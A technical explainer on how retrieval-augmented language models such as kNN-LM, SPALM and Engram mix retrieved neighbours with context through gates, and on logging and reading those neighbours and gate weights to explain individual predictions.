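# Explaining a retrieval-augmented language model by its retrieved neighbours and gate weights

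## How these models retrieve stored tokens and mix them with the current context

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up entries in a separate store while it predicts text. A plain language model predicts only from its parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and the preceding text. In one family of retrieval-augmented designs, the lookup happens at every token, and in several of these a learned number, the gate, scales how much the result counts. A person can record which stored entries were retrieved and how large the gate was. Few neural networks provide such a readable record for a single prediction. Whether this record explains the prediction or only looks convincing depends on how each model combines its parts.

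Models that retrieve individual tokens from a stored text collection appeared between 2019 and 2021, with a few hundred million parameters each. In 2026, a related mechanism, the gated lookup table, appeared in large models released by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen Team.

### Next-token prediction and context vectors

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (single characters in some experiments). Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The token that follows in the text is the target token, and training raises its probability. Researchers usually report how well a model predicts target tokens as perplexity, the exponential of their average negative log-probability, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 16 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens.

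The models below are all transformers or close relatives. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In most layers, self-attention feeds information from earlier positions into the current one, so the vector at the last position summarises the whole context by the top of the stack. This vector is the local state, $h$. To turn $h$ into probabilities, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of $h$ and the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to one.

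Contexts that are likely to continue the same way tend to get similar vectors even when they share few words. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". Any English speaker can see that the same words could follow both, even without knowing any of Dickens's titles. Khandelwal and colleagues hypothesised that language models, too, are better at recognising that two contexts are alike than at producing the right next word. If so, looking up what followed in similar contexts should improve the model's predictions.

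### kNN-LM: neighbours with one fixed weight

The model that Khandelwal and colleagues built on this idea is kNN-LM, short for k-nearest-neighbour language model. It starts from a finished language model, the base model, and leaves its parameters alone. The base model reads through a text collection once, and at every position the researchers save a pair: the vector for the context up to that point (the key) and the token that followed (the value). All the pairs together form the datastore,

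$$(\mathcal{K},\mathcal{V})=\{(f(c_i),\,w_i)\},$$

where $c_i$ is a context, $f(c_i)$ its vector and $w_i$ the next token. For WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, the training text gives 103 million entries. The text can be the base model's own training data or something it has never seen.

At prediction time the base model computes the vector $f(x)$ for the current context $x$, and a search returns the $k$ entries whose keys are closest to it. Each returned entry is a neighbour, and its value is the neighbour token. Khandelwal and colleagues use $k=1024$ and measure closeness by squared Euclidean distance. Comparing $f(x)$ with every key would be slow, so they use FAISS, an open-source search library, which groups the keys into 4,096 clusters and searches only the 32 whose centres are nearest to $f(x)$. This search is approximate and can miss a true nearest neighbour,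 but *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that approximate search generalises better than exact search, possibly because it acts as a regulariser.

The distances then become a probability distribution $p_{\text{kNN}}$:

$$r_i=\frac{e^{-d_i}}{e^{-d_1}+\dots+e^{-d_k}},\qquad p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\,:\,v_i=y}r_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from $f(x)$ to the key of neighbour $i$, and $v_i$ is that neighbour's token. Each neighbour's weight $r_i$ decreases exponentially with its distance. A token's probability is the total weight of the neighbours that have that token, or zero if none do.

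Because of the exponential, a stored context that fits much better than the rest gets nearly all the weight. One test passage, about the first New Zealand rugby team to tour Britain, stops at "a significant impact on the", and the target is "development". Several neighbours contain the words "impact on the". The nearest comes from another passage about the same tour, has "development" as its value, and gets a weight of 0.998. The next one listed, about an Australian rugby club whose impact was on "the district", gets 0.00012. By the formula, the ratio between these weights corresponds to a gap of only about nine units of squared distance.

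A neighbour's weight depends on a tuned setting as well as on similarity. This setting is the temperature, a number that divides the distances before the exponential and partly determines how fast the weights fall off. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* identifies it as one of three main reasons for the method's success. The weight also depends on which vector serves as the key. Khandelwal and colleagues tried several points in the base model's last layer and got a validation perplexity of 16.06 with the input to that layer's feedforward network, compared with 17.07 with the layer's final output.

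The last step mixes the two distributions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

$\lambda$ is a single constant, which the researchers tune on held-out text. The best value was 0.25 on WikiText-103 and 0.65 when the datastore came from a different kind of text than the base model's training data. In the rugby example, the base model alone gave "development" a probability of 0.124, and with $\lambda=0.25$ the mixture gives it $0.25\times0.998+0.75\times0.124\approx0.34$. If no neighbour had carried "development", the mixture would have given it $0.75\times0.124\approx0.09$. So $\lambda$ limits how much the neighbours can raise or lower a token's probability. Over the whole test set, adding retrieval lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 with no further training.

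kNN-LM is attractive for explanation because every neighbour is a real position in a real text, and the arithmetic from distances to final probability is short enough to do by hand, though tedious with 1,024 neighbours. However, it has no gate, so the weight on memory is the same for a rare surname as for the word "the".

### SPALM: neighbours with a learned gate

*Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong, 2021) introduces SPALM, a model with a datastore much like that of kNN-LM. SPALM mixes retrieved tokens with the current context inside the network, using weights that depend on the context. It is trained to use what it retrieves, whereas kNN-LM adds retrieval to a model trained without it.

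The researchers first train a separate, ordinary transformer language model, freeze it, and use its final hidden state for each context as the key vector. The datastore has one entry for every token of the training text. For a new position, the frozen transformer encodes the current context, and a search with ScaNN, a library from Google, returns the $K$ most similar stored contexts and the tokens that followed them. Because the transformer is frozen, each position's neighbours stay the same, so the researchers computed them all before training the main model. This took 6 to 8 hours on 1,000 processors for WikiText-103 and 18 hours on 9,000 for a larger news dataset.

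$K$ is only four for words and two for characters. On WikiText-103, one neighbour did nearly as well as four, and eight or sixteen did worse, whereas kNN-LM kept improving as it used more neighbours. A small $K$ makes the neighbours easier to read, since four tokens fit on one line.

The main model now turns each neighbour token into a vector $y_k$, using the same embeddings that it uses for input and output. It averages these vectors into one memory vector $m$, with weights that come from the local state $h$:

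$$m_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k\,y_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp(y_k^{\top}h_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(y_j^{\top}h_t)}.$$

This is a small attention step. The weight $a_k$ is large when the neighbour *token* scores highly against the local state, regardless of the distance between the stored context and the current one. Yogatama and colleagues tried adding the distance and saw no improvement. Suppose three neighbours carry "Monday" and one carries "Friday". If both words score equally against the local state, "Monday" makes up three quarters of $m$. If "Friday" scores one unit higher, its single neighbour gets a weight of 0.48. The local state therefore reweights the retrieved tokens before they enter the mixture. By contrast, kNN-LM weights neighbours by context similarity, without using the base model's scores for their tokens.

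Next comes the gate, which mixes memory with the local state, and then the softmax:

$$g_t=\sigma(w_g^{\top}h_t),$$

$$z_t=(1-g_t)\odot m_t+g_t\odot h_t,$$

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\operatorname{softmax}(W z_t).$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $w_g$ is a learned vector, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $W$ holds the token embeddings. As $g$ rises from near 0 to near 1, the mixed vector $z$ shifts from almost entirely memory from the retrieved neighbours to almost entirely the local state.

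The gate depends only on the local state $h$, not on the neighbour tokens or their distances, so it takes the same value whether the four neighbours are relevant or irrelevant. It is in effect a learned guess about how useful memory tends to be in similar contexts. Because the mixing comes before the softmax, a neighbour can also raise the probability of tokens that were not retrieved. If $m$ points towards "Monday", every word with a similar embedding gains some score too. In kNN-LM, memory can add probability only to the neighbour tokens themselves.

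The paper is also inconsistent about the gate's shape. The printed equation gives one number per position, because the inner product of $w_g$ and $h$ is a single number. But in their analysis, Yogatama and colleagues describe a 512-dimensional gate vector, and they label its plots $z$, the letter the equations use for the mixed state. A vector would suit the element-by-element product, but producing one would require a matrix in place of $w_g$. Anyone recording gates from an implementation should check the array's shape first.

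#### Three sources, one gate

SPALM draws on three sources of information. The local context is the text the transformer is currently processing, 512 tokens in the word-level experiments. The short-term memory is a cache of hidden states from the tokens just before that text, which Yogatama and colleagues adopt from an earlier model, transformer-XL. At test time on WikiText-103, the cache covered 512 or 3,072 tokens. The long-term memory is the datastore, the only one of the three that provides information from outside the current document.

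In the equations, the gate separates only two sources, the hidden state $h$ and the retrieved tokens, although Yogatama and colleagues describe it as combining local context, short-term memory and long-term memory. Self-attention uses the cached states along with the local ones at each layer, so $h$ already includes the short-term memory when the gate acts. A high $g$ indicates that the model relied on the current document, but not whether the useful part was the last sentence or something 2,000 tokens back. Distinguishing the two cases requires another test, such as emptying the cache and running the model again.

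Letting the weight vary by position, as SPALM does, gave mixed results. On enwik8, a Wikipedia dataset that models predict character by character, the fixed-weight kNN-LM did slightly worse than the same model without a datastore (1.02 bits per character against 1.01), and SPALM did slightly better (1.00). On WikiText-103 test text, kNN-LM did slightly better than SPALM.

### Engram: a gate without neighbours

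Searching a datastore at every token takes a lot of computation, and the 2026 designs skip the search. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a module called Engram that reads directly from an address it calculates from the last few tokens.

Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 percent. At each position, it then takes the last two tokens as a pair and the last three as a triple. A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a token sequence into a row number, picks a row from a table. Pairs and triples have eight tables each, and every table has its own hash function, so one lookup fetches sixteen rows. If each word is one token, the phrase "Princess of Wales" fetches eight rows for "of Wales" and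 eight for the full phrase. It fetches the same sixteen rows in every document, because the lookup doesn't compare contexts for similarity.

Each row is a vector that training has adjusted along with the rest of the model. Joined end to end, the sixteen rows form a memory vector $e_t$. Two learned matrices turn it into a key and a value, and the gate compares the key with the model's hidden state at that point:

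$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h_t)^{\top}\operatorname{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \tilde v_t=\alpha_t\,W_V e_t.$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of its dimensions. The key here is a vector derived from the memory contents and, unlike a datastore key, is not searched over. The model then passes the gated value through a short convolution, which blends in gated values from a few earlier positions, and adds the result to the hidden state just before the layer's usual attention step.

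Besides lacking a search, Engram differs from SPALM in how it combines memory with the current context. SPALM's gate divides a fixed total between memory and local state, and the model predicts directly from the result. Engram adds memory to the full hidden state, so an $\alpha$ of 0.3 does not mean that memory supplies 30 percent of the result, because its contribution also depends on the size of the value vector. Engram also adds memory earlier. In the 27-billion-parameter model of Cheng and colleagues, the modules are at layers 2 and 15 of 30, and later layers can amplify or undo what they add. Unlike SPALM's gate, Engram's gate depends on what was retrieved, so $\alpha$ can fall when the retrieved rows do not fit the context.

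The 27-billion-parameter model has four parallel streams of hidden states, each with its own key matrix and gate. With two Engram layers, there are eight gates to record per token, and Cheng and colleagues observe that not all of them show a pattern that a person can interpret.

Unlike a retrieved neighbour, a row in Engram's tables holds only numbers, with no text and no pointer to a training passage. A row may also serve more than one phrase. There are far more possible two- and three-token sequences than rows, so different sequences can map to the same row, which is called a hash collision. According to *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026), sequences with unrelated meanings may then have to share a vector. Having eight tables reduces the problem but does not remove it. Two phrases that collide in one table will probably not collide in the other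 seven. Cheng and colleagues name collisions as one source of the noise that the gate is meant to suppress.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two released models that change the design in ways that affect how it can be interpreted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash hashes sequences of up to four tokens and fetches 24 rows at each of two layers. It drops the convolution, which would mix in memory from earlier positions controlled by those positions' gates. This makes its gates easier to interpret, because the current position's gate controls everything the module adds there. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the convolution and has a single memory layer that fetches 16 rows per lookup. Both models also apply a signed square root to the gate's score before the sigmoid, so their gate values are not directly comparable with those of the original Engram.

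Both cases are full-scale models. DeepSeek's two tables take up 189 GiB, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), a post about the software that serves the model. The post places them at layers 1 and 14 because it counts from zero; Chen and colleagues call the same layers 2 and 15. The Qwen tables hold 51 billion parameters in addition to the main network's 125 billion, according to the Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026).

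### Which way the weight points

These papers define their gates and weights in opposite directions, so it is easy to read a result backwards. A gate near 1 means that the model uses almost no memory in SPALM, but that it adds memory at almost full strength in Engram. Even for kNN-LM, Khandelwal and colleagues use $\lambda$ to weight the neighbours, while Yogatama and colleagues use it to weight the base model when they restate the same method.

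From here on, *memory weight* means the weight on long-term memory, which is $\lambda$ in the original kNN-LM, $1-g$ in SPALM and $\alpha$ in Engram. A larger value always means that more of the memory enters, but the scale differs between models. In kNN-LM the memory weight is a share of the final probability, in SPALM it is a share of a vector that still has to pass through the softmax, and in Engram it is a multiplier on a term the model adds.

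### Which systems leave a trace to read

Of the models covered so far, only SPALM provides a full trace, with readable neighbour tokens and a learned gate at each position. kNN-LM also retrieves readable neighbours but mixes them in with a constant weight, while Engram has a learned gate but no neighbours to inspect.

| System | What a lookup returns | Readable tokens? | Learned gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
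| SPALM | next tokens from 2 or 4 similar contexts | yes | yes |
| kNN-LM | next tokens from up to 1,024 similar contexts, with distances | yes | no, one constant |
| Engram and its relatives in DeepSeek and Qwen models | learned vectors | no | yes, several per token |
| COUNT | frequent next tokens, with scores | yes, as corpus totals | no |
| Over-Encoding, LongCat-Flash-Lite | learned vectors | no | no |
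| Passages in the prompt | stretches of text | no neighbour tokens | no |

COUNT is a curious in-between case. Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The COUNT*, go back to counting. Their table lists, for each stored sequence of tokens, the tokens that most often followed it in a large corpus, each with a score based on how often. The model looks up the longest sequences that match the end of the current context, takes the output vectors $B[w]$ of the listed tokens, and adds their weighted sum to the embedding $e_t$ of the current token before the first layer:

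$$b_j=\sum_{w\in L_j}s_j(w)\,B[w],\qquad f_t=\frac{b_1+\dots+b_J}{J},\qquad h^{(0)}_t=e_t+f_t.$$

Here $L_j$ is the list of tokens stored for the $j$-th of the $J$ matching sequences, $s_j(w)$ is the score of token $w$ in that list, and $h^{(0)}_t$ is the vector that goes into the network. A person can read the listed tokens and their scores, which isn't possible with Engram. But the scores are totals over a corpus, so they can't be traced to an individual passage, and there is no gate weight to show how much the tokens contributed at this position. After the first layer, their influence is as hard to trace as that of any other input.

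Other models add learned vectors for short token sequences to the input without a gate. Magnusson and colleagues give the equation for one such method, Over-Encoding, in the form that the LongCat models use. The method hashes the sequence, fetches a vector from each table, projects the vectors to the model's width and sums them. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that these vectors make up 31.4 billion of LongCat-Flash-Lite's 68.5 billion parameters. That model has no retrieved neighbours or gates to inspect.

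Most people now use "retrieval-augmented" for the arrangement that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, define as a frozen language model coupled to a searchable body of text, where a retriever finds evidence relevant to a query and the model generates its answer from the query and the evidence. The system usually pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt, where self-attention processes them in the same way as the question. A user can list the passages, and that list may be useful, but it covers a whole answer or a large part of one. The system doesn't retrieve a stored next token for each word of the answer and has no gate to weight the passages against the rest of the prompt, so explanation by neighbours and gate weights cannot be applied to it.

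## Recording and reading the neighbours at each position

SPALM and kNN-LM retrieve tokens that a person can read, but neither model prints them. To use them in an explanation, someone has to save the search results while the model runs, match each one to the word it helped predict, and judge how relevant it was. Most of this is bookkeeping, but errors in the log can make relevant neighbours look random and irrelevant ones look convincing.

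### Building the log

The log needs one row for each neighbour at each position. Each row holds the position, the target token, and the neighbour's token, rank, distance and datastore entry number. The entry number identifies the source context, the text that came before the stored token. The datastore doesn't hold that text, so it has to come from the original collection.

kNN-LM retrieves the neighbours with the smallest squared distance, while SPALM's search library retrieves those with the largest inner product. A large logged value therefore means a poor neighbour for kNN-LM but a good one for SPALM.

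Ranks alone don't show how close the neighbours are, though they would be simpler to record. The appendix of Khandelwal and colleagues is a good model for a log because it lists each test context with several source contexts, their tokens and their weights. In a passage about Anzac Day, the first neighbour comes from a near copy of the test passage and has a weight of 0.995. In a passage about a mushroom, ending "In age, it", the first neighbour has a weight of 0.031, and the next two listed have 0.029 and 0.028. The rank 1 neighbour therefore dominates the prediction only in the Anzac Day passage.

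The tokens that the model retrieves after reading $x_t$ are candidates for $x_{t+1}$, so the next step is to align them with $x_{t+1}$. It is easy to put them beside $x_t$ by mistake, because the vector comes from that position. In the news example below, the first neighbour exactly matches the target for 11 of 29 words when the alignment is correct, and for none when the neighbours are shifted one word too early. A match rate close to zero is therefore a reason to check the alignment before suspecting a fault in the retriever.

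Once the rows are aligned, a neighbour is an exact match if its token and the target token are the same item in the vocabulary. Comparing printed words is less reliable because two different tokens can look alike on the page. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, a token can include the space before a word.

A person then sorts the remaining neighbours into near matches and irrelevant ones. A near match fills the same slot with the same kind of content, such as another weekday or another dollar amount. This sorting relies on judgement, and almost any word can seem related to another after the fact, so it's best to write the rule down before looking at any neighbours.

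The last step is to compute the match rate over the whole sample:

$$\text{match rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[v_{t,1}=x_{t+1}\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of positions, $v_{t,1}$ is the token of the first neighbour, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are equal and 0 otherwise. Near matches don't count here. Anyone who reports them should give them a separate figure.

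The search is the slow part, so it makes sense to save the queries and results on the first pass. In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) stored the query vectors, retrieved entries and distances for kNN-LM. The first pass took hours, but afterwards they could try many memory weights on WikiText-103 in under five minutes.

### A news sentence with four neighbours per word

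Yogatama and colleagues show SPALM's neighbours for a sentence from the WMT news dataset, in which Elizabeth Warren proposes $20 trillion in federal spending on health care. Their figure shows four neighbour tokens above each of the 29 words. The table below lists seven of these positions, labelled by the sorting rule above.

| Token just read | Target | First neighbour | Neighbours 2 to 4 | Label |
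|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth | Warren | Warren | Warren, Warren, Warren | exact at rank 1 |
| on | Friday | Monday | Sunday, Tuesday, Wednesday | near |
| proposed | $ | using | breaking, wiping, a | irrelevant |
| $ | 20 | 166 | 10, 16, 5 | near |
| in | federal | spending | federal, funding, equity | exact at rank 2 |
| next | decade | 10 | five, three, eight | near |
| health | care | insurance | -, coverage, care | exact at rank 4 |

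The first row shows a pattern that Yogatama and colleagues saw in many other examples. One position earlier, the neighbours for "Elizabeth" include "Like" and "Perhaps", which often begin sentences. Once the context includes the first name, all four neighbours are the right surname. The retriever can find the surname only for people who appear in the training text.

The weekdays and amounts are useful near matches. The word "on" doesn't determine which day comes next, but a weekday is clearly the right sort of word. The neighbours of "decade" match more loosely. They are all numbers, which would fit if the sentence went on to count years.

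The neighbours for the dollar sign show why the log should include source contexts. "Breaking" and "wiping" could both follow "proposed", even though they look irrelevant next to "$". They may come from articles about Warren's other proposals, such as breaking up technology companies or wiping out student debt. The figure prints only tokens, so a reader can't check where they came from.

Over the whole sentence, the first neighbour matches the target at 11 of 29 positions (38 percent), and at least one of the four neighbours matches at 16. Yogatama and colleagues observe that retrieval becomes more accurate as the model processes more of a sequence. The matches here support that only loosely. The first neighbour matches 3 of the first ten words, 2 of the next ten and 6 of the last nine, which include the stock phrase "taxes on the middle class".

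### The same reading for characters

The second example is a passage from enwik8 that begins "Even before the Soviet invasion", with two neighbours per character. In "before", "Soviet" and "invasion", the first neighbour is wrong for the opening letter or two and correct for every remaining letter. Many words can follow "Even", but after "Even be", "before" is a strong candidate, and it appears many times in the datastore.

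Yogatama and colleagues also point to the double square brackets that mark links in Wikipedia's source text. A neighbour that supplies the second bracket after the first is an exact match, but it reflects a formatting rule and doesn't indicate the topic. Near matches are also less informative for single characters than for words, since another weekday in place of "Friday" is informative but another letter in place of "S" usually isn't.

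### Match rates over a whole sample

Yogatama and colleagues also computed the first-neighbour match rate on each dataset's development set, which is held out from training, because two examples can't show how often retrieval finds the right token.

| Dataset | Unit | Vocabulary | Datastore entries | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | word or piece of a word | 33,060 | 110 million | 33% |
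| WMT news | word or piece of a word | 50,259 | 852 million | 44% |
| enwik8 | character | 256 | 94 million | 70% |

The 70 percent for enwik8 doesn't mean that retrieval works twice as well there as on WikiText-103, because characters are easier to match than words. With only 256 symbols, a wrong context is much more likely to carry the right token by chance, and many characters are nearly certain once a word has begun. A word-level match also requires the whole word or piece to be right. If each character matched independently with probability 0.7, all five letters of a five-letter word would match only 17 percent of the time ($0.7^5\approx0.17$). This calculation illustrates how much the two scales differ, but it doesn't estimate a word-level rate, because the matches aren't independent and misses tend to fall at the starts of words.

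The two word-level rates are easier to compare, but the news datastore is almost eight times larger, and news stories repeat names and phrases. Either of these, or the different vocabularies, could explain the 11-point difference.

A single average also hides large differences between common and rare tokens. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, measured kNN-LM's hit rate, a more lenient measure that counts a success if the target appears anywhere among the neighbours. They re-split WikiText-103 to put more rare tokens in the test text. With 1,024 neighbours, the hit rate was close to 100 percent for tokens with at least 100,000 entries in the datastore and below 50 percent for tokens with fewer than ten.

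In one of their examples, the target is "song", which has 67,141 entries, and the three nearest neighbours are all "song". In another, the target is "FreeBSD", an operating system name with six entries, and the three nearest are "the", "Perl" and "a". A log should therefore give match rates separately for common and rare tokens. Otherwise words like "song" and "the" will make up most of the average, although readers are likely to care most about names and technical terms.

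Nishida and colleagues also looked up each stored entry's nearest neighbour in the datastore, a check that needs no test text. For tokens with fewer than ten entries, that neighbour usually had a different token. Rare words are hard to retrieve partly because their entries are scattered among entries for other words.

### How many neighbours to show

Yogatama and colleagues tried five values for the number of neighbours in SPALM on the WikiText-103 development set.

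| Neighbours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.0 | 18.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.4 |

"Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models" uses four neighbours partly to keep the comparison with kNN-LM fair, because kNN-LM did better with four than with one. The paper also suggests that more neighbours might hurt because SPALM's search doesn't require a stored context to end in the same word as the current context. This lets in related words but may add noise when the number of neighbours is large.

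The log should include every neighbour that the model used, not only the first. SPALM uses four, and its weights don't depend on rank, so the fourth neighbour can get a larger weight than the first.

Showing every neighbour that kNN-LM retrieves is impractical, because the WikiText-103 validation text has about 217,000 tokens and 1,024 neighbours for each would fill 222 million rows. A readable display has to show only the top-ranked neighbours, and Drozdov and colleagues give examples of what it can miss. In one passage from a book, a theatre is full "from pit to gallery". The first neighbour is "dome", from a description of a crowded theatre in another book, and "gallery" appears only at rank 6. In a sentence by Thoreau about floating down a "historic stream", the first neighbour is "French" and "stream" first appears at rank 42.

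A short list of neighbours is safer if it also gives the total weight of those it omits. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the context ends at "Bizet's" and the target is "Carmen". Two of the three listed neighbours carry "Carmen", with weights of 0.356 and 0.069. The total for "Carmen" is 0.624, so about 0.20 comes from neighbours the table omits. For the mushroom passage, the four listed neighbours together have only 11 percent of the total weight.

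### Random positions or chosen ones

Yogatama and colleagues call their news example "cherrypicked" and write that a model without the datastore may well have predicted the same words from the local context. The example shows what retrieval looks like in a favourable case, but only a comparison with the memory removed can show whether the model needed the neighbours.

Khandelwal and colleagues instead examined positions where the neighbours gave the target a much higher probability than the base model did. That was a sensible way to learn why retrieval helps, but someone who reads only those examples won't see cases where it fails.

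A claim about typical behaviour requires a reasonably large sample of positions, drawn at random before anyone looks at the neighbours. If the true match rate is 44 percent, a sample of 29 independent positions has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 38 percent in the Warren sentence is very weak evidence about the dataset. A thousand positions would reduce the error to 1.6 points. Adjacent words aren't independent, since "Elizabeth" makes "Warren" easy to retrieve, so scattered positions are more informative than one long passage.

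Choosing positions to investigate a particular mistake is fine, as long as the selection rule is reported with them. It also helps to record how many consecutive words each source context shares with the test text. Drozdov and colleagues removed entries that overlapped with the evaluation text by eight or more words, and most of kNN-LM's improvement on WikiText-103 disappeared. A near copy of the test passage is a legitimate neighbour, but a log full of near copies mostly shows that the dataset contains repeated text.

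### Approximate or exact search

Approximate search can log different neighbours from an exact search, and the logged distances can be slightly wrong because the library compresses the vectors. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* separates these effects for kNN-LM. The base model had a perplexity of 21.75. Adding retrieval lowered it to 19.17 with approximate neighbours and approximate distances, 19.67 with approximate neighbours and exact distances, and 19.74 with both exact.

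Khandelwal and colleagues found the opposite for distances. Using full-precision vectors improved their perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06. The temperature may explain part of the disagreement. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* reports that exact distances do better with the full datastore once the temperature is tuned, provided the neighbours still come from the approximate search.

For an explanation, the log has to contain the entries and distances that the running model used, regardless of which search predicts better. Some of the entries returned by an exact search run afterwards never reached the model, even if its list is tidier.

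Exact search is still useful as a check on a small sample, especially for rare words. Nishida and colleagues found that compression distorts the vectors of rare tokens more than those of common ones. If a rare target is missing from the neighbours, exact search can show whether the approximate search missed a close entry or the datastore contained none.

### Two ways to misread a source context

A complete log can still mislead, most likely because SPALM's source contexts suggest that it drew on the articles its neighbours came from, such as one about health policy. The part of SPALM that makes the prediction receives only the embedding of each neighbour's token. All four neighbours for "Warren" produce the same vector, so the memory vector is the embedding of "Warren". Replacing all four with "Warren" entries from unrelated articles would not change the prediction.

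The source context helps to explain why the search returned an entry, but the predictor doesn't take it as input. In kNN-LM the source context has slightly more influence because its distance from the query affects the prediction, but the only other part of the passage that the prediction uses is the next token.

The second problem is that SPALM's frozen retriever and its main model encode text separately. For example, the retriever lacks the main model's cache of earlier text. Two contexts can therefore be close in the retriever's representation but quite different in the main model's, so a list of neighbours is weak evidence of which contexts the main model represents similarly.

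This mismatch can improve prediction. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* compared keys for kNN-LM, using inner products to measure closeness. Perplexity was 21.10 when the key was the same vector that the base model uses for its own prediction, and 19.10 when the key came from an earlier point in the same layer. Retrieval helped more when it gave a different view of the context, but that difference also makes it harder to use the neighbours to explain how the base model predicts.

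One way to measure the mismatch is to build a second datastore from the main model's own local states, search it at the same positions, and count the neighbours that appear in both lists. The second list would be for inspection only, since SPALM never used it.

### Neighbours used in the prediction and neighbours looked up for inspection

Many interpretability tools also print similar training examples beside a prediction, and their output can look just like a SPALM log. In SPALM and kNN-LM, the examples were inputs to the prediction, at least through their tokens, whereas in other systems someone looks them up separately to help a person understand a component the model used to make the prediction.

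Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduce PRISM, a language model that is easy to confuse with a neighbour-based one. It has a bank of learned vectors called prototypes. At each position it picks the few that are most similar to the final hidden state $z_t$, and adds up their contributions to the token scores:

$$\ell_t=W r_t+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}_t}a_{t,i}\,W p_i .$$

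Here $\ell_t$ holds the scores for all tokens, $W$ is the output matrix, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of active prototypes, $p_i$ is a prototype and $a_{t,i}$ is its activation. The residual $r_t$ is the part of $z_t$ that the prototypes don't account for.

One example from Ley and colleagues uses a model trained on simple children's stories. The text is about fixing something broken and ends with the words "with a little". Sixteen prototypes are active. One mainly supports "bit", another supports "help" and "work", and a third supports "love", "care" and "kindness". Beside several of the prototypes, Ley and colleagues print nearby training contexts, which make it much easier to see what each prototype represents.

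However, the equation computes the scores from only the prototypes and the residual. The training contexts illustrate the prototypes, and deleting one from the display would not change the prediction. The choice of contexts isn't arbitrary, though, since training pulls prototypes towards real contexts. Earlier prototype models for images tied each prototype to one training example. Ley and colleagues instead made each prototype the centre of a cluster, because a single context has one recorded next token, while a prototype has to represent a range of possible continuations.

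*MLP Memory* (2025) removes the neighbours differently, by training a network to output a distribution like kNN-LM's without a search. The network replaces a datastore that takes up nearly 500 GB for WikiText-103 even with a small base model, but it leaves no entries to log. Someone could search the old datastore alongside the network and print the results. Those neighbours would illustrate what the network was trained to imitate, but they would not have been used in the prediction.

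Another approach is to add a datastore to a model that lacks one. *TokenShapley* (2025), a method for attributing a model's output to individual tokens, uses kNN-LM because ordinary language models have no built-in neighbour search. The neighbours contribute to the combined model's predictions, but they are not evidence about how the original model made its predictions without them.

Lookups made for inspection can still supply a useful control. *LatentLens* (2026) interprets the vectors that a language model computes for image patches by finding the phrases with the closest vectors. Its annotation examples pair each retrieved phrase with a random phrase that contains the same token. For the token "bald", the retrieved phrase mentions the blue shirt a bald man is wearing, and the random one is "smiling bald man". The same control would work for a SPALM log. A person would see the retrieved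 source context and a random context for the same neighbour token, without knowing which is which, and rate how relevant each is to the current text. If the random contexts score just as well, the apparent relevance comes from the token alone.

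## Measuring where retrieval helps and where it misleads

SPALM's match rate of 44 percent on news text counts every position where the first neighbour token is the target, including those where the base model would have predicted that token anyway. After "the United States of", the neighbours will probably all be "America", but almost any language model can finish that phrase without them. Finding out whether retrieval helped requires comparing predictions made with and without memory.

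### What a match rate leaves out

A quick version of the comparison records whether the first neighbour token matches the target, and whether the base model's most probable token does, for each position. This table uses invented counts for 1,000 positions.

| | Base model right | Base model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbour right | 380 | 60 | 440 |
| First neighbour wrong | 140 | 420 | 560 |
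| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

The match rate is 44 percent, but the base model is also right at 380 of the 440 matches, so the neighbour has no error to correct there. Copying the first neighbour could correct errors at most at the other 60 positions, 6 percent of the total, and could introduce errors at the 140 positions where only the base model is right. Always copying it would lower accuracy from the base model's 52 percent to 44 percent. A perfect gate, which picked the right source whenever either was right, would reach only 58 percent.

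The matches are concentrated on easy tokens. The first neighbour is right at 60 of the base model's 480 errors, but it would be right at about 211 if matches were independent of those errors.

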